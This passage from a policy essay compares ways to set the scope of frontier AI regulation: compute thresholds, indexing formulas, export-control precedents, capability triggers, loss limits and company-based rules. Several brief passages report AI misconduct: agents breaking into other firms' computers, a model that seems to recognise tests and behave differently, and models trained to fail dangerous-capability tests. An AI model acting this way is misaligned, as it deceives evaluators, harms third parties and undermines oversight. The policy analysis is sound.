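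A legislature that doubts its agency will act can instead build in a margin. Heim and Koessler suggest regulators could set a threshold about ten times lower than current evidence requires, to allow for future improvements made after pretraining. Algorithmic progress alone could use up a tenfold margin in one to two years. The lower threshold would also cover many more models from the start. In Kumar and Manning's data for 2023, four models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and 19 exceeded 10^24.

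### Adjusting the number by formula

SB 1047's dollar amounts would have updated automatically. From 2026, they were to rise each year with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. The state already publishes the index, so the formula uses only public data and works without any official having to act. A company can also predict the next figure fairly well while planning a training run.

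Consumer prices have little to do with the price of compute. With inflation at 3% a year, a $100 million threshold rises to $109 million after three years. If the trend in compute prices continues, a dollar will then buy 3.3 times as much compute. The amount of compute needed to meet the cost condition therefore rises about 3.6-fold, from 1.4 × 10^26 to 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP, almost entirely because chips get cheaper.

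A threshold in dollars is thus a compute threshold that rises by about 50% a year, whether or not it is indexed. That suits a law meant to spare small companies, but it is a poor fit for a law about capability, because the same money buys a better model each year.

A formula that holds capability constant needs a different index. One proposal is effective compute, which adjusts the compute used in training for progress in algorithms, as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law could then apply to any model whose training was equivalent to more than 10^26 FLOP at 2023 algorithmic efficiency. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* objects that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, and that someone would first have to choose a measure of performance.

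The choice of method could decide whether the law applied. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 would have an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP if efficiency had improved threefold a year since late 2023, which is well below the threshold. If efficiency had improved sixfold a year, the model's effective compute would be 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the threshold.

A yearly index also adjusts the threshold by the same amount for every developer, although their techniques differ a great deal. The law would treat a model as more capable than it is if its developer used outdated methods, and as less capable than it is if the developer's methods were ahead of the field. A regulator could measure each company's efficiency separately, but only with access to the research that companies guard most closely. Even a perfect index would only keep the threshold at a constant level of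 capability, and the risk at that level would change as defences improved.

### A fraction of the largest training run

Kumar and Manning examine thresholds that depend on the largest training run so far. In their example, at the start of each three-month period, a regulator looks up how much compute was used to train the largest existing model. The rule then covers any model trained in that period with at least a tenth as much. With Grok 4 as the largest known model, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If a company then trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold for the next period would be 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

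The table gives median forecasts of how many new models a year would fall within a factor of about three, ten and 32 of the largest training run. Its last two columns show how fast the median forecast totals for the fixed thresholds grow. This growth is only a rough guide to the number of new models.

| Year | Within a factor of 3 | Within a factor of 10 | Within a factor of 32 | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 |
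|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 6 | 14 | 20 | 22 | 7 |
| 2026 | 7 | 15 | 22 | 32 | 17 |
| 2027 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 23 |
| 2028 | 8 | 15 | 23 | 48 | 34 |

The number of new models above the moving threshold would vary more than the medians do. For the tenfold version, the 90% range in 2028 is seven to 35 models. In the historical data, the number within a factor of ten was seven in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. But these figures go up and down, whereas the number of new models above a fixed threshold keeps rising. An agency with enough staff for 35 new models a year would probably have enough for several years, as long as models from earlier years didn't need much further attention.

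The method depends on knowing how much compute the largest run used, which developers usually keep secret. Outside estimates based on benchmark scores are typically off by a factor of about two, and the threshold would be off by the same factor. A regulator could require companies to report their totals in confidence. But if it then announced a threshold of 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, everyone would know that the largest run had used ten times that. Rounding the threshold would protect the secret but make the threshold less accurate.

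A large training run can also last three months or more, so it may begin under one threshold and end under another. A law could solve this by applying the threshold in force on the day training started.

Models that are overtaken by larger ones are a harder problem. If the threshold rises from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP at the end of March, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in February is covered, but an identical one trained in April is not, though it is no safer. A rich company could even exempt its own smaller models by training one enormous model, which would raise the threshold. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous capability, so a rising threshold misses more of the models it should cover.

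Heim and Koessler also discuss thresholds of this kind and think regulators should still be able to change them. A law could make the formula the default and let an agency replace the result with its own number. If the agency failed to act, the threshold would at least keep moving, unlike the one in SB 1047. But it would only move up, which prevents over-inclusion and makes under-inclusion worse.

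### The strongest model that anyone can download

Under the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework required a licence to export the parameters of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced open-weight model on a combination of widely used benchmarks.

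The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was available for free. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the exemption made no difference at first. But if someone had later published a model that took 4 × 10^26 operations to match, the threshold for closed models would have risen to that figure without any official amending the rule.

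This method needs less secret data than setting the threshold at a fraction of the largest training run, because anyone can test an open-weight model. But developers can't be sure in advance whether a model will be exempt, since the threshold could move in either direction. A stronger open-weight model would raise it, while better algorithms would lower it by reducing the number of operations needed to match the current one. If that number fell from 4 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would lose its exemption. Only models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer were unaffected by such changes, because the licence requirement never applied to them.

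Even at a single moment, the number of operations needed to match a given model is hard to work out, because it depends on whose methods one assumes. Suppose a typical developer would need 4 × 10^26 operations to match the best open-weight model, and a company with better methods trains a stronger closed model with 2 × 10^26. If the calculation assumes typical methods, the rule exempts the closed model because it used less compute. But elsewhere in the document, the bureau describes the exemption as covering models less powerful than the best open-weight one, which would mean the closed model needs a licence. Exporters could classify their own models, using published guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask the bureau to do it.

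The reasoning suits export controls better than safety rules. A downloadable model may make it pointless to steal a weaker closed one, but it doesn't prevent accidents at the company that runs the closed one. If a company's agents break into another firm's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the damage is the same whether or not a stronger model is free online.

The exemption never had a real test. The bureau issued the framework as an interim final rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025, but gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May.

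### The precedent of computer exports

US officials had already spent years updating a similar limit. During the 1990s and early 2000s, companies needed a licence to sell powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia. The limit was set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which is a measure of a computer's speed rather than the total work it has done.

Presidents revised the controls seven times between 1993 and January 2002, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. Together, the revisions raised the limit nearly a thousandfold. The table shows the main steps.

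| Date | Limit above which exporters needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1993 | About 200, implied by the thousandfold rise |
| Before January 1996 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for most exports |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| By the end of 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Four of the seven revisions came between February 2000 and January 2002, when each new limit lasted less than eight months on average. Even so, a thousandfold rise in about eight years works out to only 2.4-fold growth a year. Compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, so a threshold that kept pace with it would rise a thousandfold in a little over four years.

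Officials did raise the limit, so the question is whether they had good reasons. A 1998 law required the president to justify each increase to Congress by examining whether other countries sold comparable computers, what military uses the computers freed by the increase might have, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found that the justification for the 2002 increase did not properly address any of these points.

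The justification relied mainly on a forecast that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors and a speed of close to 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available by early 2002. The justification named ten companies that would make them, but GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was producing such a server by May 2002. Some of the others had no plans to. The computer industry, which had asked for the increase, supplied the forecast, and the Commerce Department had not done its own study of foreign supply. Officials said that industry had made its case informally, and senior officials told GAO that the department lacked the resources for such studies.

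The old limit of 85,000 MTOPS affected few sales. In 2001, the department received 16 applications to export computers at or above that limit and approved all but one.

Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the US Defense Department's military computing needs. A 2001 report from the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency had concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. The new limit was 19 times as high. Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the limit on the market and on what it believed it could control. So the government had updated the limit to keep pace with what companies could sell, and each increase allowed more risk.

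The Commerce Department rejected GAO's criticism and said it had reviewed the controls thoroughly. A serious argument for giving up on a strict limit came from the State Department, which said that controls on powerful computers no longer worked because countries could link smaller machines into clusters and get the same performance. But in an October 2001 analysis, the Defense Department found that clusters did not offer comparable capabilities, and GAO added that some countries had struggled to build them.

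Coordination with other countries was slow. In 2002 the United States raised its limit without the agreement of the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates such controls. The group's limit was still 28,000 MTOPS. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), the group revised its list in December 2002, and the bureau updated its regulations to match a year later. An AI threshold shared by several governments would be similarly difficult to update, which is a drawback of the consistency that California's law asks officials to seek.

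Meanwhile, the unit used to set the limit, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), was becoming obsolete. GAO's *Export Controls* explained in 1998 that MTOPS indicated a computer's raw speed but not how well it would perform a particular task. By December 2000, GAO was examining concerns that rapid technological advances had made the controls ineffective. Clustering was part of the reason, since a buyer could combine several computers that were each under the limit. Training compute has a similar weakness, because it measures one model's training, while developers can also gain capability from other models, tools and longer reasoning.

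By 2002, neither government nor industry considered MTOPS a valid measure, according to GAO, but the government kept using it. Donald Evans, the Secretary of Commerce, explained that replacing it would require a change in the law. The president could therefore raise the threshold several times in two years but could not replace the measure. The United States replaced MTOPS in 2006 with a measure called adjusted peak performance.

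SB 1047 would have let its agency change the FLOP figures but not adopt a new kind of test. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission change the thresholds and also supplement the benchmarks and indicators used to identify the most capable models, so it could give more weight to what models can do without new legislation.

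## Do capability-based triggers age better?

A capability-based trigger applies a rule to a model because of what the model can do, regardless of how much compute its training took. If a beginner can make a pathogen with a model's help, a test can reveal this whether the developer used 10^26 FLOP or 10^24. Unlike a compute threshold, the trigger can therefore still cover such models when better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train them. But capability triggers go out of date in other ways, at a rate that depends on their design.

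### Designation by a regulator

In principle, the upper tier in the EU's AI Act is defined by capability. A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for the decision:

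- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access
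- the number of registered end-users

Three of these criteria measure size and two measure reach. Only the evaluations measure capability directly, and the Act does not assign weights to the criteria. The Commission could therefore designate a small model distilled from a much stronger one, even though it would look unremarkable on the three size criteria.

Designation has no single number that can go out of date, but the Commission's 36-person evaluation unit would have to find the right models among all those below 10^25 FLOP and justify each decision. A developer cannot calculate beforehand whether the Commission will designate its model. If it does, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also update the criteria, but in February 2026 it gave that work a lower priority than reviewing the compute threshold.

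### Named dangerous abilities

AI companies have written capability triggers for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of 12 developers, nine of which set capability thresholds. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, hacking, and the automation of AI research.

Anthropic's framework at the time had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It reached the higher one if it could substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. OpenAI's framework required safeguards before release for models with "High" capabilities, and during development as well for models with "Critical"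 ones.

A developer can test whether a model has reached such a threshold by running a trial with people. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of asking novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without it. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helps.

How well a threshold ages depends on what the model is compared with. OpenAI compared a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind used a baseline without generative AI. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Suppose one company publishes a model that gives beginners substantial help with a weapon, and a second company then builds an equally helpful one. The second model reaches a threshold based on the tools of 2021 but may not reach Meta's, because beginners can already get the same help from the first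 model. A comparison with current tools measures the extra danger from one release, but a series of slightly more capable models could make a dangerous ability common without any of them crossing the threshold.

Regulators have started to rely on these company thresholds. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain which thresholds they use to judge whether a frontier model could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers choose the thresholds themselves, but the law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for measurable risk tiers based on capabilities. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier has to add a new one.

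Triggers based on named abilities come closer than the other designs to the harms that lawmakers worry about. But a list covers only the dangers someone thought to include, and in 2025 only some frameworks covered large-scale persuasion or models that copy themselves to other computers. Words such as "significantly" and "substantially" also leave room for dispute.

### A score on a combined index

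A law could avoid such words by using a number, such as a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who predict a model's score on a benchmark as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. They leave out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

The formula lets researchers compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose test A has a difficulty of 1, test B has a difficulty of 2, and both have a slope of 1. One model scores 73% on test A, so its capability is 2, because σ(2 − 1) is 73%. Another model scores 62% on test B, so its capability is 2.5, because σ(2.5 − 2) is 62%. The second model is more capable despite its lower score. The difficulties come from the results of other models that took both tests.

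The scores also correspond roughly to the length of tasks that models can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to this relationship, which gives about seven minutes for GPT-4o and three hours for GPT-5. The formula explains 85% of the variation between models on a logarithmic scale, so a legislator could use it to get a fair idea of what a threshold of, say, 150 means.

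Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is the public version. Its scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models improve. However, the scores are least certain at the top, where a law aimed at frontier models would rely on them most. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard those are. Epoch AI's data gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an error range of 151.5 to 158.4. If legal duties began at 155, regulators could not tell from the score whether they applied to Google.

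The units are also arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, and adding new results can change old scores. A law that used the index would have to specify which version and who calculated it. Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

*General capability and capabilities generally*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to treating such a score as a measure of general capability. People design benchmarks around what current models can and cannot do, so the score partly reflects which tests they chose to build. Even a perfect general score would not show whether a model can help make a weapon. An index is better suited to deciding which models need a closer look than which safeguards they need.

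### Pretraining loss as a limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using a measurement that developers can make before a model is finished. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, or by perplexity, which expresses the same information. If p is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

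loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A better model gives the right tokens higher probabilities, so both numbers are lower.

Pachocki suggested that developers adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each limit until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Pachocki's post included figures from Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, who found that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026. According to 机器之心, Pachocki favours loss because it summarises a broad range of abilities, does not saturate as benchmarks do, and can signal abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may bring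 its own risks.

Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss accounts for better pretraining methods. If a new method reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the resulting model is just as close to the limit.

Anthropic's Kaplan raised the main objection, pointing out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

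| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. California's compute threshold has the same problem, since by CSIS's count it covers GPT-4.5 but not o3. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's text, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives a rough minimum for what a model can do, but no maximum.

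A limit on loss would therefore have aged badly over the past few years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 might have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to the end of 2025, including its first reasoning models. Mowshowitz also cautions that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for that.

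Kaplan's comparison is a decisive argument against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki did not propose such a limit. Pachocki mentioned "other measurements" in the proposal and listed advances outside pretraining among its weaknesses.

### Gaming a limit on loss

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its model's loss look worse with almost no downside. According to 机器之心, it could change how it shrinks the training adjustments towards the end of pretraining, or train the model partly on a goal other than predicting the next token. Neither change would necessarily weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. A developer could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or misreporting its results.

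Kaplan also expects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. Anthropic ran automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four models that went through later training together, and the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. The scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledges that this is weak evidence. There are only four models, and Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its score. Stronger pretraining can also make a model harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning.

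The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes a more favourable view. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version in which developers agree not to train models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They think it would be good, though not as good as some alternatives.

Larsen and colleagues agree that companies could game a perplexity measure. In their extreme example, a very capable model does almost everything without the letter Z. If it gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity becomes infinite the first time a Z appears in the test text, because −ln(p) is infinite when p is zero. An auditor would spot that trick easily but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out abilities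 that the company has hidden. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as gaming, because a company might have good reasons to change how it splits text into tokens or to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about what happens when the limit ends. Companies would keep finding better algorithms under the limit, and could use them all at once when it was lifted or when one company broke it. Someone could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms too. They also find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into an AI that outperforms human AI researchers.

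They still support the proposal as it stands, because a delay provides time even if companies later make up some of the lost progress, and because a first standard can be improved. They think comparing companies is a minor problem, since an outside body could put together a shared test set. Pachocki's post does not say who would judge whether a company had crossed a limit.

### How capability triggers go out of date

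Suppose a legislature had passed a law in 2023 regulating any model that scored above 85% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The law would have singled out GPT-4 at first, but later leading models would have passed the threshold too. Raising the threshold to 95% would not have helped, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. The law would now depend on a test that no longer distinguishes leading models and whose scores companies have stopped reporting.

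An index avoids this problem, but the number of models above any fixed score still grows. On Anthropic's version, the company's best scores rose by about 22 points a year between early 2025 and mid-2026. At that rate, a threshold set at the best model's score would be 20 points below the new best score within a year, and other developers' models would be passing the threshold too.

The cost of reaching a fixed capability threshold also falls much faster than the cost of a fixed amount of compute, because it falls with better algorithms as well as cheaper chips. A capability threshold meant to cover only a few leading companies would therefore start covering other companies even sooner than a compute threshold would. If the rule is aimed at a particular danger, though, the legislature meant to cover those extra models.

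The EU avoids a fixed level by defining high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 capability units of each other, while the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the tenth model was only about four months behind the first. If "match" allows a gap of 0.2 units, a model that equals the leader today could fall out of the definition in about four months without any change in its abilities.

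It is also unclear which models count as the most advanced. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model scored 186.3 in November 2026, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. If unreleased models count, Fable 5.2 may no longer match the best, and developers of rival models cannot know what their models are being compared with. If only released models count, the definition leaves out the most capable model.

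### When a list of traits describes ordinary products

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. People who violate the bill's bans could face up to 20 years in prison.

The bill would also ban some systems that are not yet superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

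Reason objects that AI already in use has such traits, and cites the sponsors' press release as evidence. The release said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another trait on the list.

The wording of the bill largely supports this objection. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Reason concedes that it is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. On a narrow reading, a system has to automate the whole process of AI research, which the models now on sale may not do. On a broad reading, automating one part is enough, so an ordinary coding assistant that can write and run an AI experiment would be illegal,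 even if its owner used it only to build shopping websites.

The sponsors might not see this as a mistake, since they also want to pause advanced AI development. But according to their summary, the new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as unauthorised hacking, which suggests they expect some models to stay in use afterwards. Removing the ability to speed up AI research would be harder, because it overlaps with general skill at programming and science. A legislature could instead specify a measurable level, such as how much faster a research team works with the system. But as models improve, ordinary products could reach that level too.

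### Tests come late and can miss abilities

Developers can estimate compute before training, but they can't test capabilities until there is a model to test. By the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, the model's parameters may have been stored on poorly protected computers for months. The developer's own staff or AI agents may also have started using the model, so a test just before public release can come too late.

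Tests can also understate what a model can do. Suppose a law covers any model with an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. In AISI's tests, the best models reached that success rate on two-hour tasks with 2.5 million tokens, and on 14-hour tasks with 50 million. The law would cover these models only if they were tested with the larger token budget, so it has to specify the budget as well as the tools the models can use.

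Seven of the 12 companies in METR's comparison say they try to bring out a model's full abilities in tests, but some models may recognise a test and behave differently, as Anthropic suspects of Fable 5.2. A developer may also benefit from a low result. Kaplan argues that companies would not weaken their own products. That applies to general skill, which customers pay for, but few customers pay for knowledge of pathogens, so a developer could train a model to fail a biology test without losing sales. If the knowledge is still there, someone who steals the parameters might recover it with further training.

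When a model fails a capability test, the result is weaker evidence than when it passes. An evaluator who gets a model to break into a well-defended network has shown that the model can do it, but if the evaluator fails, a more patient attacker might still succeed. Regulators can allow for this by setting the trigger below the level they consider dangerous, or by requiring a second test from an outside team with access to the model's parameters.

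### A low filter, then a test

The usual answer is a two-stage scheme like the one Heim and Koessler recommend, in which developers above a compute threshold must test their models and their further obligations depend on the results. The EU and California already do this to some extent, because developers above their compute thresholds must assess capabilities. But California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is too high for a first filter, since it misses most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

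Suppose a law sets its filter at 10^24 FLOP and has capability triggers for hacking and biology. A model meets the hacking trigger if it succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks, measured with 50 million tokens. It meets the biology trigger if novices in a trial do significantly better with the model than with the tools of 2021. A company plans to train a dense model with 40 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, training will take 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) FLOP, or 3.6 × 10^24, which is about a third of the EU's threshold and a twenty-eighth of California's.

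| Stage | Finding | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, above the filter | Notify the regulator, protect the parameters and plan the tests |
| Quick biology test | No better than a search engine | Nothing more for biology, so no trial with novices |
| Hacking test | 80% success on 14-hour tasks, above the trigger | Strengthen security, restrict hacking requests, report incidents and hire an outside evaluator |
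| Reinforcement learning six months later | Abilities may have changed | Repeat both tests |

If the model had managed only two-hour hacking tasks even with the full token budget, the early precautions would have lapsed, and the company would have paid for the tests and some temporary security. Under either of the existing compute thresholds, the company could have released the same model without these tests, unless the Commission had designated it.

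Neither the compute total alone nor a general index score would have shown that the company needed safeguards against hacking but not against biological weapons, though an index score could help with screening. According to Faisal, Kaplan would also use several measurements: loss as an early warning, then a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) thinks the last two deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

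The low filter brings in small companies. At the trend price for late 2026, renting chips would cost about $760,000 for this training run and about $210,000 for a run exactly at the filter. A trial with dozens of novices could cost a large share of that. The first tests therefore have to be cheap, perhaps an automated set that the regulator supplies, and only models that do well on them would go on to expensive trials.

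The regulator would also need to lower the filter as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could build an equally capable hacking model with less than 10^24 FLOP after about 14 months. If it falls sixfold a year, that would take about nine months. To cover such a model, the regulator would need a power like the EU's to designate models below the filter, and someone would have to tell it that the model existed.

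## Should rules cover companies instead of models?

An entity-based rule applies to a company because of its revenue, spending or activities, whatever the size of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the main case for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The rules could then apply to everything the company does with AI, including experiments, models it keeps for its own use, and models too small to reach any compute threshold.

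### Risks outside any single model

Some risks from AI companies involve no particular model. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check designed to prevent such failures. A law about how developers handle their largest models would not address these risks. Theft of methods also matters more as algorithms improve, because a stolen method that triples efficiency is worth about as much to the thief as three times the chips.

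Other risks come from combining models. In one example, a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Together they could be dangerous, even if neither is dangerous alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether hundreds of small models running in parallel are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in a year later, which is a reason to take the question seriously.

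Goemans (2026), in a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, likewise argues that rules for models become less effective as more progress comes from outside the base model. The outside sources Goemans lists include inference compute, the software around a model, and access to restricted assets, such as biological data or military hardware. A moderately capable model could be dangerous in a company that holds a large private collection of pathogen data, and tests of the model alone would not show that.

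Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking. A bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's own processes fail, so US law largely regulates the bank. By contrast, manufacturers rarely do anything that makes a drug riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can assess drugs one at a time. AI services resemble bank products more than drugs, since developers keep changing their models and safeguards after release. New York has put its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, in charge of its frontier AI law. The department has broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

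The federal executive branch is considering another idea from finance, a self-regulatory organisation. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, the organisation's rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers. Developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Lawmakers would still have to define "frontier developer".

A rule for companies also makes it less important to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found in any of its models, and report big decisions in between. It would also have no reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, because a company above a spending threshold is covered whatever its tests find. Under a capability-based trigger, a developer that finds such an ability becomes subject to the law as a result.

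### Revenue and compute in the state laws

California and New York use company size only alongside compute. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended California's SB 53 so that it would apply only to developers with both more than $100 million in yearly revenue and a model above 10^26 FLOP. The committee wanted to spare small start-ups. By September lawmakers had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, but had also created a lower tier for developers that met only the compute test.

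The duties in that lower tier are light. According to the enacted text in AGORA, a smaller developer releasing a frontier model must publish facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Only a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act originally used a spending test. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, it covered companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to a summary on JD Supra. It exempted universities doing academic research. Hochul thought the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and had already agreed on changes with the legislature. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California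 Makeover* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster concludes that fewer developers will count as large.

The heavier duties apply only to companies that meet both the compute test and the revenue test. The compute test excludes companies that have not trained a very large model, and the revenue test excludes those that may be unable to afford compliance. The table applies both tests to five invented companies.

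| Company | Above 10^26 FLOP? | Revenue above $500 million? | Heavier duties under SB 53? | AI research spending above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company: 3 × 10^26 FLOP, $20 billion revenue, $15 billion research spending | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory without products: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $1.5 billion research spending | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Efficient AI company: 8 × 10^25 FLOP, $2 billion revenue, $1.2 billion research spending | No | Yes | No | Yes |
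| Supermarket chain: 10^24 FLOP, $50 billion revenue, $30 million AI research spending | No | Yes | No | No |
| Start-up with a dangerous model: 4 × 10^24 FLOP, $5 million revenue, $20 million research spending | No | No | No | No |

A revenue test alone would cover the supermarket chain, but SB 53's compute test excludes it. The compute test also exempts the efficient AI company, which has no duties under SB 53. The laboratory without products has only the law's basic duties. New York's original test would have treated that laboratory as a large developer if it had spent more than $100 million on compute for its frontier models.

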